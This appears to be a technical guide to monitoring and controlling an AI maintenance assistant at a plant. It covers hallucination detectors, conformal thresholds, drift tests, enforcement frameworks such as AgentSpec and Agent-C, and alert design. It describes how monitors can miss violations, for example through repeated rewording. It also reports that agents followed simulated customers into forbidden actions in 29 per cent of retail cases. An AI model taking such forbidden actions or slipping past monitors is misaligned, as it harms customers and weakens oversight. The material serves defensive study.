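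The monitor's safety filter uses a dictionary of unsafe concepts, sorted into ten categories such as risk assessment and emergency procedures. An example of an unsafe statement is that a gearbox repair needs no fall protection because the gearbox is away from the hatches. The filter converts the assistant's response into an embedding and measures its distance from the dictionary's entries. If the distance is below a threshold, the filter treats the response as unsafe and alerts the operations and maintenance manager. When a person confirms that the alert was correct, the response is added to the dictionary.

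A separate check looks for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the model made up. The assistant answers the same request several times, and the monitor compares the answers. In the published illustration, nine of ten sentences are similar, and the monitor marks the tenth as a hallucination because it differs too much. Walker and colleagues also define a score that compares answers with known facts. That score could help in testing, but a live monitor rarely has the correct answer.

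The results are preliminary. The wind farm's records were too terse to use, with entries such as "Work in A4", so the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write safe and unsafe sentences for each category. They measured how often the filter's classification matched ChatGPT's label. No maintenance expert had verified the labels, and the sentences did not come from an assistant responding to real alarms.

Walker and colleagues compared two measures of distance. Cosine similarity, which uses the angle between two embeddings, matched ChatGPT's labels for 62.5 to 92.5 per cent of sentences, depending on the category. The earth mover's distance, which measures how much one distribution of numbers must shift to become another, matched 50 to 85 per cent. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe sentences, guessing would match about 50 per cent. The reported figures are probably too high, because the researchers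 tried many thresholds on the test sentences and reported the best result for each category. The size of the test is also unclear, because the paper describes 20 sentences per category, but 62.5 per cent of 20 is 12.5 sentences.

The design still has useful features, particularly that it sends alerts to a named manager and learns from the ones the manager confirms. The experiment cannot establish how many dangerous recommendations the filter would catch on a real turbine. The evidence for the hallucination check is even weaker, consisting of a single illustration.

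### Semantic entropy

SafeLLM's repeated answers rely on the common idea that a model that is guessing will probably guess differently each time. Comparing the wording of the answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because "the bearing is worn" and "wear in the bearing" are the same diagnosis. Semantic entropy instead measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) traces this measure to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023.

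The monitor first asks the model the same question several times, at a setting that makes the answers vary. It then uses a language model to test whether each pair of answers implies each other, and puts answers that do into one cluster. Finally, it calculates the entropy of the clusters:

`H = − Σ p(c) log p(c)`

Here `p(c)` is the share of answers in cluster `c`, and the sum covers every cluster. The monitor can find this share for any model by counting answers. If the model's maker provides the probability of each answer, the monitor can instead weight the answers by probability, as in the version in *OpenHalDet* (2026).

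Suppose the assistant diagnoses the vibrating pump 15 times. It identifies the bearing as the cause nine times, a misaligned shaft three times and a blocked inlet three times, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is about 0.41, using base-10 logarithms. It would be 0 if all 15 answers were the same and about 1.18 if all 15 were different.

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 706 questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or what is wrong with the patient. Two OpenAI models answered each question 15 times, and the researchers rejected every question whose answers had an entropy above 0.3. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

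| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions left after filtering | 47% | 71% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 77% | 50% |
| Right answers rejected | 30% | 12% |

(The paper's summary gives 63.8 per cent for GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering, but its separate results for the two sets of images add up to 68.3.)

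The filter rejected wrong answers far more often than right ones. But among the answers it kept, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's and almost a third of GPT-4.1's were wrong. Both models are old and were weak at reading scans, so a current assistant should start from a higher accuracy. A plant would have to measure on its own questions whether the filter catches a larger share of that assistant's remaining mistakes.

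With GPT-4o, the method took about six seconds per question, which is a long time in a cockpit emergency. It cost about 72 cents per question, mostly for comparing the answers with one another.

### An assistant that repeats the same mistake

The method relies on consistency as a sign of correctness. Suppose the assistant's document collection contains an old manual that gives the wrong tightening torque for the pump's bolts, and the assistant repeats that figure all 15 times it is asked. The entropy is then 0, the best possible score, and the monitor passes an error that could let the bolts loosen again.

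In the radiology test, GPT-4.1 answered 125 questions about what was abnormal in an image. Its answers were consistent enough to pass the filter on 31 questions, but it was wrong on 28 of those. Its accuracy was lower after filtering (9.7 per cent) than on all the abnormality questions (12.8 per cent). The filter worked better on questions about which organ or type of scan an image showed, but a radiologist most needs to find abnormalities.

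Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in general-knowledge and science questions. They called a model's wrong standard answer self-consistent if 15 varied answers all had the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, about as good as guessing or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores partly follow from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the model's answers agreed. It is more worrying that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. As models improve, this method could therefore miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

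In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in small models answering general and medical questions. They improved detection by adding a classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The classifier requires access to the model's internals and questions with known answers, and it helped least on the hardest medical questions.

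A second model can also help, because models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model made self-consistent errors and found that a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. When they trained and tested the detector on the same kind of question, adding internal signals from a second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

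The second model offers much less protection against the old manual, because two models that read the same wrong page are likely to repeat its torque figure. Tan and colleagues' models answered from memory, so their low overlap doesn't apply to assistants that share a document collection.

Another signal is the probability that a model assigns to its own words, which takes less computation because it doesn't require repeated answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, this probability distinguished GPT-4o's right answers to medical licensing questions from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. In the drug-safety study, however, Hakim and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that the translations experts judged more accurate tended to have higher word-by-word uncertainty. An operator that flagged uncertain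 text without first testing the signal could have sent the better translations for review and let the worse ones through.

Disagreement between answers is therefore a good reason to show them to the supervisor, but every answer should still go through the other checks, even when the answers agree.

### Checking claims against the cited documents

The monitor needs the current manual to catch the old torque figure. It can split the assistant's answer into separate claims and find the passage cited for each one. It then checks that the cited document is current and covers this pump, and whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The monitor can compare numbers and part names exactly, but it needs a language model to judge the meaning of a claim such as "the noise indicates a blocked inlet".

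Hakim and colleagues used the exact method for drug names. Their program looked up every drug in the original report and the translation, using dictionaries that linked brand names to generic ones, and flagged any drug that appeared in only one of them. In a sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name the model had invented. It could miss a misspelling if the correct spelling also appeared in the translation. When the researchers compared descriptions of side effects the same way, many failed to match even in translations by people, probably because these descriptions use more ordinary words.

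Broader checks raise more false alarms. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from retrieved documents. A purpose-built detector reportedly caught almost all of the assistant's hallucinations, but only 36 to 57 per cent of the answers it flagged contained one, depending on the version of the assistant. Many of the other flagged answers were refusals or incomplete. GPT-5 then classified every flagged answer as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear, and only the first two counted as hallucinations.

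A second reader of this kind can reduce the false alarms that reach a supervisor, but it does not check the answers that the first detector passed, and it may discard a real error. A plant should also check for omissions. Ignoring them suited a study of hallucination, but in a plant a missing test run can be as dangerous as an invented step.

A document can support a claim that is false. The manual may be wrong, or it may correctly describe worn bearings when the pump being diagnosed has loose bolts. Checking claims against documents catches invented and outdated ones, but detecting a wrong diagnosis usually requires measurements from the machine.

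### What conformal prediction guarantees

The detectors so far produce scores, and somebody has to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing one so that a set of possible answers contains the correct answer at a stated rate. The guarantee is:

`P( the set contains the correct answer ) ≥ 1 − α`

If `α` is 0.1, the set must contain the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time. The method assumes nothing about the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets.

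Suppose a plant has 99 past faults with confirmed causes, none of which the developers used to train the assistant. For each fault, an engineer takes the probability that the assistant gave to the true cause and subtracts it from 1 to get a score. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85, as the threshold. For a new fault, the monitor keeps every cause with a score of 0.85 or less, or a probability of at least 0.15. If the assistant gives the bearing a probability of 0.60, misalignment 0.25 and the inlet 0.10, the monitor keeps the bearing and misalignment, and the supervisor knows to check both.

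The guarantee applies to the whole set of answers, so the assistant's top answer may still be wrong. It is also an average over many faults and many possible samples of past cases, so it can hide poor results on a rare but dangerous type of fault. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), a conformal hallucination detector came close to its target detection rate on average, but its rate varied more across different mixtures of cases than that of a method designed to handle changes in the mixture.

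Above all, the guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. A new pump model or a hotter summer can break this condition. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on questions from one exam subject and tested them on questions from another. They did this for 16 models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below the 90 per cent target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

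The remedy gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. It improved coverage, mostly where the standard method had done worst, but made the sets somewhat larger. It needs a batch of new questions, though not their answers, so it would be of little use on the first day with an unfamiliar pump.

Changing a model's settings can also make a threshold unreliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and the kind of question the same but varied two settings. These were the temperature, which controls how sharply a model favours its most likely answer, and the precision of its stored numbers, which operators often reduce to save memory. On one difficult exam, coverage averaged 90.2 per cent across eight small models when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold. With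 other settings, it averaged 63.9 per cent, and 50.8 per cent in the worst case. Some other mismatches did little harm or made the sets needlessly large, so an operator cannot predict the effect without testing.

A plant could set a threshold for every configuration it might use and apply the most cautious one. This preserves the guarantee for those configurations but makes the sets larger. The plant should also record the configuration with each recommendation. If a supplier changes the settings without telling its customers, continuing to display 90 per cent coverage is worse than displaying no coverage figure.

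These studies used multiple-choice or classification questions. That format works for picking a fault from a list, but not for writing a paragraph of repair advice, because nobody can list every acceptable paragraph in advance.

### Drift over weeks

Some changes happen too slowly to be detected by checking a single recommendation. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, uses the term model drift for a loss of performance caused by changes in the data or in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. It advises hospitals to track changes in their patient population and in a system's outputs, to validate new versions on a fixed set of test cases, and to compare predictions with what happened to the patients.

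A monitor at the invented plant could track the share of repairs that the assistant advises postponing. One standard test for a slow change is the cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses that would each look harmless:

`S_new = max( 0, S_old + observed − expected − slack )`

Suppose the usual share is 20 per cent, the slack for ordinary variation is 3 points and the alarm limit is 10. Over four weeks the share is 24, 26, 27 and 28 per cent. The running sum of the excess over 23 per cent rises to 1, 4, 8 and then 13, so the monitor raises an alert in the fourth week. A limit of 30 per cent for any one week would have raised no alert. A smaller slack or a lower alarm limit would detect drift sooner but raise more false alarms. An engineer should set both using past weeks when nothing was wrong.

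The alert doesn't show the cause. The supplier may have updated the model, or the plant may have fewer urgent faults in spring. To tell these apart, staff can ask the assistant the same 100 test questions every week. If its answers change, the assistant or its document collection has probably changed. If they stay the same while its daily advice changes, a change in the mix of faults is the more likely explanation.

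A fixed set of questions will not detect that the correct answers have changed, for instance after the plant fits a different type of seal. Staff therefore also have to compare the assistant's diagnoses with what technicians find when they open the pumps. This comparison gives the most direct evidence of drift in accuracy, but the evidence arrives late. It is also incomplete, because technicians don't open a pump that the assistant has wrongly declared healthy until it fails.

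### Scoring detectors by the harmful errors they catch

Researchers have often scored these detectors on how well they recognise novel inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor exists to discard wrong predictions and should be scored on how well it does so. In their experiments on standard datasets, very good novelty scores could give a false impression of safety, and the scores did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is novel.

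A detector can identify every unfamiliar case and still miss most dangerous errors. In a hypothetical test of 200 recommendations, 20 concern unfamiliar equipment and 10 contain a dangerous error, but only 2 of those 10 concern unfamiliar equipment. A detector that flags exactly the 20 unfamiliar cases gets a perfect score for novelty but misses 8 of the 10 dangerous errors.

There are two reasonable arguments for keeping novelty checks, which report when an input is outside the operating domain. Engineers cannot score a detector on errors in situations nobody has foreseen, because they have no examples with known answers. A safety case also covers only the conditions it describes, so a correct answer outside them is partly luck. However, these arguments do not justify treating success at detecting such inputs as evidence that the monitor catches wrong advice.

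Some errors matter far more than others, so a plant should have engineers rate the harm that each error in the test set could cause. It should report the share of dangerous errors caught separately from the false alarms. The number of alerts these rates produce each day depends on how rare the errors are. The test set should include both ordinary-looking mistakes, such as the bearing diagnosis, and correct but unusual advice, such as the recall, because a detector that only measures novelty will misjudge both.

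The plant should also test each detector at the threshold it intends to use, because an AUROC averages over all thresholds and can hide failure at the strict ones. In one test, Phillips and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model answer biomedical questions and tried to set an entropy threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers at 15 per cent or less. The entropy methods could do this only by rejecting nearly every answer, because too many wrong answers were among the ones the model gave most consistently.

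## What the monitor does after it finds a violation

A verdict of "violated" has no effect at a plant until a person or a program acts on it. Detection ends with the verdict, and enforcement changes what happens next, for example by keeping a proposal off the supervisor's screen. In the NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) draw this distinction between runtime monitoring, which only observes a system, and runtime assurance, which also triggers a response, such as a warning alarm, a shutdown or a switch to a backup.

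Enforcement works better for bans than for duties. A monitor can withhold a proposal to isolate train B while train A is out of service, but withholding text will not get train A repaired by its deadline. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents with the same limit. It blocks an action that breaks a ban or lacks a required earlier step, but it can't judge a duty that depends on a later step until the run ends.

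A monitor also has less control when an assistant gives advice than when an agent acts. It can block an agent's action in the software, but a supervisor can order the isolation of B without any advice. The monitor can therefore enforce the plant's rules on what the assistant may propose, but it can only warn people about the rules for their own actions.

### Six possible responses

Suppose the assistant proposes isolating train B while A is out. The table lists what the monitor could do next.

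| Response | Time it needs | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Record the violation for a later audit | Almost none | The supervisor may accept the proposal without knowing about the violation |
| Annotate the proposal with a warning | Seconds, for the supervisor to read it | The supervisor may overlook a correct warning or obey a false one |
| Ask the assistant to revise | Seconds to minutes per attempt | The new version may break another rule or hide the same violation |
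| Hold the proposal until an authorised person approves it | Minutes to hours | Good advice may arrive too late |
| Withhold the proposal | Almost none | After a false alarm, the user loses good advice |
| Return the user to the approved procedure | Seconds if the monitor can open the right page, otherwise minutes | The procedure may not cover the situation |

The monitor can ask the assistant to revise a forbidden proposal without showing the supervisor the rejected version. TRAC's interventions similarly changed an agent's output before it took effect. But each revision gives the labeller another chance to miss the violation. Suppose the labeller overlooks 10 per cent of forbidden proposals and the assistant keeps rewording the same one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With one revision, there are two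 versions and the chance is 19 per cent. A plant should therefore allow only one revision and show the supervisor the rejected version as well.

If the monitor withholds a recommendation, it should notify the user. Someone who sees an empty screen may conclude that the assistant found no problem.

### Enforcing written rules on AI agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tested several of these responses on agents that act on their own. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. In this format, the ban on isolating B might look like this:

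```
rule @hold_isolation_of_B
trigger isolate
check
    is_train_B
    A_out
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If both conditions are true, the agent has to wait for the user's permission. The other standard responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the language model review its own plan. The format has no time operators such as "once", so a rule about earlier events needs a condition with code that searches the history.

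The researchers gave a programming agent 750 risky requests, such as copying sensitive files. The agent refused many of them and planned to run 422 programs, of which AgentSpec flagged 333. In two categories of request, AgentSpec flagged nothing because the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. In the other categories, it flagged 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they could do no harm, whereas an automatic block would have stopped them.

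In a second test, an agent controlling a robot arm completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks without AgentSpec, depending on the type of hazard, and none with it. AgentSpec also reduced the share of safe tasks the agent completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In a third test, a self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios, each based on an earlier violation.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results apply to hazards that somebody has foreseen. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, some of the actions they required were crude. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop a robot from watering a houseplant. Another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which may prevent one collision but cause another from behind. The hand-written rule instead adjusted the distances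 for following, yielding and overtaking.

Checking the conditions took an average of 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. The checking time doesn't include the response to a violation. Stopping an agent takes almost no time, but asking a user means waiting for an answer, and a self-review means waiting for the language model to finish.

#### Agent-C: rules about the order of actions

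*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, Agent-C, whose rules can directly state the order of actions. One rule lets a shop's agent open an order only if the agent has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that person. Before each tool call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks the updated trace with a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, the language model has to generate a different call.

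The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. The table gives the results without and with Agent-C.

| Agent's model and task | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
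| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

In another 34 tasks, the simulated customers tried to make the agent do something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing in 29 per cent of the retail cases. With Agent-C, no model did so.

Completion improved partly because the researchers counted a task as a failure if the agent broke a rule to finish it. The figures therefore do not show how many useful actions Agent-C blocked. But enforcement can also raise task success by blocking forbidden actions that would have corrupted records beyond recovery, according to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). Enforcement could help in a similar way at a plant, where isolating the wrong train may make the rest of the day's work impossible.

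Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on the Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-32B, agents using AgentSpec followed the rules in 84 per cent of retail runs and 79 per cent of airline runs. They completed fewer retail tasks than agents using Agent-C but slightly more airline tasks, 39 per cent compared with 36 per cent. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and Wang and colleagues might have written better ones.

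Agent-C slowed the ordinary tasks to an average of 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 333 without enforcement. AgentSpec's own checks take milliseconds, so most of its extra 76 seconds probably came from what the agent did after a rejection, and that delay matters more to a plant than the time the checks take.

Agent-C's perfect compliance scores follow from its design. It never returns a call that breaks a rule. If the language model runs out of attempts, Agent-C issues an error message, which changes nothing and always complies because no rule refers to it. This design suits a shop, where a customer can wait for a refund, but it would not suit a system in which doing nothing is dangerous.

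### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple backup

An aircraft in flight cannot respond to a software error by doing nothing, so engineers can pair a complex controller with a simpler one that can take over. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this design, called the Simplex architecture, to the computer scientist Lui Sha and dates it to 2001.

In a Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better than the backup, but engineers cannot fully verify it. The backup is simple enough to verify. A trusted monitor switches to the backup when a set condition becomes true.

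The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 10 metres, and the level can rise by at most 0.1 metres per second. If detection, switching and recovery together take 8 seconds, the monitor has to switch at or below this level:

`10 m − (0.1 m/s × 8 s) = 9.2 m`

A lower threshold would add a safety margin, but it would also interrupt the complex controller more often without need.

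With this arrangement, an error in the complex controller won't necessarily make the tank overflow. Safety depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the calculation of when the backup can still recover, so engineers have much less to verify than if they had to prove that the complex controller never fails.

### The NASA and ASTM documents for aviation

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has a standard for this kind of design, F3269. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active. It replaced a 2017 edition. The committee had drones in mind, but the standard may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. Brat and Pai's recommendations are preliminary and are meant to inform the Federal Aviation Administration and later standards. Neither document is a regulation.

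| Part | Brat and Pai's recommendations | ASTM F3269-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It works in all foreseeable conditions, checks its inputs and stays available when the system it observes fails | It watches continuously, detects that the aircraft will leave a safe state and always selects exactly one source of output |
| Switch | It disconnects the complex function and engages the backup without making the system unstable | It obeys only the monitor and passes on exactly one output at all times |
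| Backup | It is safe from any state in which the monitor might call on it, and does not fail for the same reasons as the complex function | It uses only trusted data, is ready when selected and keeps the output within safe bounds |

ASTM distinguishes the safe bounds, such as 10 metres in the tank, from the threshold that triggers a switch, such as 9.2 metres. The designer has to account for the time that each step takes, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard also defines where the design offers protection:

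`covered conditions = (conditions the monitors can detect) ∩ (conditions the backups can handle)`

The symbol ∩ means that a condition must be in both sets. If a monitor can detect a dangerous water level during a power cut but the backup needs mains power, the design doesn't cover power cuts.

The documents differ on how far runtime assurance can replace ordinary checks on the complex function. ASTM presents it as another way to meet safety requirements when a function has not gone through the usual aviation process, but warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai would keep all the usual obligations, because the complex function may interact with the rest of the aircraft in hazardous ways the monitor was not built to handle. Their position is also safer for a plant, because a monitor that checks the two-train rules does nothing about a wrong diagnosis, so having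 one is no reason to skip testing the assistant.

The ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s is an example of the design, with the pilot as the unverified controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not respond to the alert, the system takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. The manoeuvre is a convincing backup because almost any pilot would prefer it to hitting the ground.

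### Why advice is harder to back up than control

Advice often has no safe default like that climb. If the assistant wrongly blames a vibrating pump's bearing, the monitor can't safely substitute a fixed answer such as "check the bolts", because the next vibrating pump may have a blocked inlet. The approved procedure is usually the best backup, but it may not cover the fault, which may be why the engineer asked the assistant.

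The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the backup, but a backup must be ready when the monitor selects it and must use only trusted data. A supervisor who has already read the assistant's wrong diagnosis cannot forget it. The monitor should therefore check a recommendation before anyone sees it, so the assistant cannot display text as it writes. This check may delay a long answer by several seconds.

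The requirement for exactly one source of output does not transfer either. A switch can disconnect a controller, but a supervisor may be weighing the assistant's advice against a procedure and a colleague's opinion. The monitor can only make clear which text the plant has approved.

Silencing the assistant also becomes a hazard once people rely on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that the safest response depends on the task. An immediate stop, for example, can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, if the monitor cuts off the assistant when a technician has completed step 6 of 12 in returning train B to service, some valves may be open and others closed. The monitor should instead open the approved procedure at the last completed step.

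Another possible backup is the assistant's previous version, if an update introduced the fault. In Qin and colleagues' simulated tests of a robot arm, returning to an earlier version worked in 79.8 per cent of cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade, so the monitor needs a further backup for when this fails.

Switching back to the monitored system also needs more care when that system gives advice. Under ASTM's standard, the monitor may return control to the complex function once it behaves acceptably again. But if an assistant has quoted an old manual, its next answer may comply only because the question was about something else. A person should find the cause before the assistant answers that kind of question again.

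### Ten hours to decide, then two minutes

Suppose train A is out of service until noon. At 22:00 the night before, the assistant proposes isolating train B at 08:00 to replace a seal, when A will still be out. The monitor detects the conflict immediately and has ten hours to resolve it.

The monitor holds the proposal and asks the assistant for one revision. The assistant suggests starting at 14:00, after A's return, and the monitor conditionally approves that time. The supervisor sees both proposals, along with the rule and the assumption that A will return at noon. If nobody has answered by 08:00, the first proposal expires and B keeps running. The existing schedule is a good backup here, much like the simpler controller in Simplex. The delay could still matter if the seal is leaking badly, so the alert should include the seal's condition.

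Suppose A is still in pieces when an alarm signals that B's bearing is heating up rapidly. The operators have about two minutes before the pump could seize. The assistant recommends stopping B immediately to save the bearing, which would leave the plant without a working train.

Holding the recommendation for approval would use up the two minutes unless someone who can approve it is already in the room. Revision would not be much faster. At the air traffic study's slowest labeller setting of 38 seconds per call, checking the original and one revision would take 76 seconds, plus the time the assistant needs to write the revision. Agent-C's solver can run for up to two minutes before timing out. Withholding the recommendation would keep dangerous advice from the operators but leave them without help.

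The decision between showing and withholding depends partly on how often the monitor is right. Let `p` be the share of these alerts that are correct, `F` the harm if the operators follow bad advice, and `S` the harm if they miss good advice. If the operators would follow whatever appeared on the screen, withholding does less harm on average when:

`p × F > (1 − p) × S`

On 152 recorded agent runs, 89.6 per cent of the violations that Li and colleagues' monitor reported were real. If `p` is about 0.9 at the plant too, withholding is better unless missing good advice would do more than nine times as much harm as following bad advice, as it might in an emergency. Brat and Pai suggest that more false warnings may be acceptable from a more safety-critical monitor. That is reasonable if a false warning only takes up attention, but less so if it also removes advice that somebody needs.

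Operators who read a warning won't necessarily follow whatever appears on the screen, and showing them an approved procedure lowers `S` because it gives them an alternative. The monitor should therefore put the reason and the procedure at the top of the screen: "Stopping B leaves no working train. A is out of service. Use the procedure for high bearing temperature." It should leave the assistant's recommendation visible underneath, marked as a violation, because the log may be wrong about A and the operators may know it. A senior operator may also have legal grounds to depart from the licence in an emergency, and needs to see the recommendation to consider it.

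The plant has to choose these responses in advance for each kind of recommendation, because nobody can work them out during the two minutes. That includes deciding how long a hold may last and what happens when it expires.

### When the monitor is unavailable

A crashed monitor raises no alerts, so supervisors may mistake an outage for good behaviour. ASTM's standard requires designers to make sure that component failures are detected and handled, but the method depends on the system.

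At the plant, the monitor could send a signal every few seconds to show that it is running, and the assistant's display could mark each recommendation as unchecked until the monitor returns a result. Because the monitor can keep sending the signal after its labeller has stopped working, staff should also feed it a known violation every day, on a test copy of the trace, and confirm that the alert arrives.

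Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor not fail under the same conditions as the system it observes. A power cut that shuts down both the assistant and its monitor is less dangerous, because the advice stops along with the checks. It is worse if the assistant keeps working while the monitor is down, or if both rely on a maintenance log that has stopped updating. In the second case, the monitor appears to work but checks every proposal against outdated equipment status, so it should treat a log with no recent updates as an outage.

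During an outage, a system can fail closed, withholding all recommendations, or fail open, letting them through unchecked. The better choice depends on what people can do without the advice.

| Recommendation | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance time for next week | Fail closed | The existing schedule still applies |
| A low priority for a condition report | Fail closed | Staff can sort the reports, as they did before |
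| A diagnosis in an emergency that a procedure covers | Fail closed and open the procedure | Operators have approved steps to follow |
| A diagnosis in an emergency that no procedure covers | Fail open and mark it as unchecked | An unchecked idea may be better than none |

Failing open is therefore the exception, for cases in which having no advice could do more harm than a wrong recommendation. People under pressure are the least likely to notice an "unchecked" label, which is a good reason to keep the list of exceptions short, but not to eliminate it. If the operators have run out of approved steps, hiding a possible diagnosis does not make them safer.

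Failing closed works only if people can still do the job without the assistant. Staff who have not sorted condition reports by hand for two years will be slow, and a report of a leak may wait behind reports of broken chairs. A plant that plans to fail closed should have its staff practise working without the assistant and keep enough qualified people on shift to do it.

After an outage, the monitor should process the missed events in order. It should check any recommendation that a supervisor accepted during the outage before work on it begins. If the work has already started, the monitor should report any violation to the supervisor immediately, because a crew may still be able to put train B back into service.

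## Reporting to supervisors without overloading them

Holding a proposal for approval protects a plant only if the approver reads the alert, understands it and has time to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention offers little protection when a problem is discovered too late, or when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. Control room staff also receive alarms from the equipment, so every alert from the monitor takes attention away from something else.

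### Who needs what, and how soon

| Person | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or engineer using the assistant | Whether the recommendation breaks a rule, and what to do instead | Before acting on it |
| The shift supervisor | Proposals on hold, open violations and any monitor outage | During the shift and at handover |
| The safety manager | Alerts per rule, the share that were right, and the reasons for overrides | Monthly, or immediately after a serious violation |
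| The regulator | The plant's account of a reportable event, with the trace as evidence | Within the legal deadline |

When an event looks reportable, the monitor can start a timer and name the person who has to decide whether to report it. A US nuclear plant has only an hour to notify the NRC of an emergency departure from its technical specifications, so that person can't wait for the monthly summary. The monitor should not report to the regulator directly, because many of its alerts will be wrong and the plant has to find out what happened first.

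Every alert also needs a second recipient in case the first does not respond. For the assistant's 22:00 proposal to isolate train B at 08:00, the plant might give the shift supervisor an hour to acknowledge the alert before it goes to the duty manager. But acknowledging an alert only shows that somebody saw it. The day shift starts at 07:00, so a supervisor who acknowledges at 22:10 and then forgets will have gone home before the work is due to begin. The alert should stay open until someone makes a decision, and the outgoing supervisor should hand it over to a named person on the day shift. If a crew has already started the work, the monitor should alert the crew at the same time as the supervisor.

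### What an alert should contain

The first line of an alert should state the consequence in plain words, for example "Isolating train B at 08:00 would leave no working train." The rest of the alert can go below that line for anyone who wants to check. Here is the full alert for that proposal, assuming train A failed on Monday morning and is due back at noon on Tuesday.

| Part | Text of the alert |
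|---|---|
| Recommendation | Isolate train B on Tuesday at 08:00 to replace the pump seal |
| Rule | Site rule 12, version 3: do not start work on one train while the other is out of service |
| Witness | Staff found A inoperable on Monday at 06:10 (log entry). A is due back on Tuesday at 12:00 (work order) |
| Uncertainty | A's return time is a forecast. The log was last updated at 21:52 |
| Time left | 10 hours until the work would start. The proposal expires at 08:00 |
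| Choices | Reject it; move it to 14:00, if A is back by then; correct A's status; refer it to the duty manager |

The supervisor can see from the words "site rule" who may change the rule, and an auditor can use the version number to find the text that applied on the day. The supervisor can also see from the time left whether they can still telephone the maintenance planner. The international standard on alarm management, IEC 62682, has an entry for "allowable response time" (IEC, 2022).

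When an alert is uncertain, naming the doubtful fact is more useful than giving a figure such as "87 per cent confident", because the supervisor may be able to settle the fact by asking the crew. Such a figure would be a poor way to express the uncertainty unless somebody had checked similar figures against what turned out to be true. The alert could also give a track record, such as "14 of the last 20 alerts under this rule were right".

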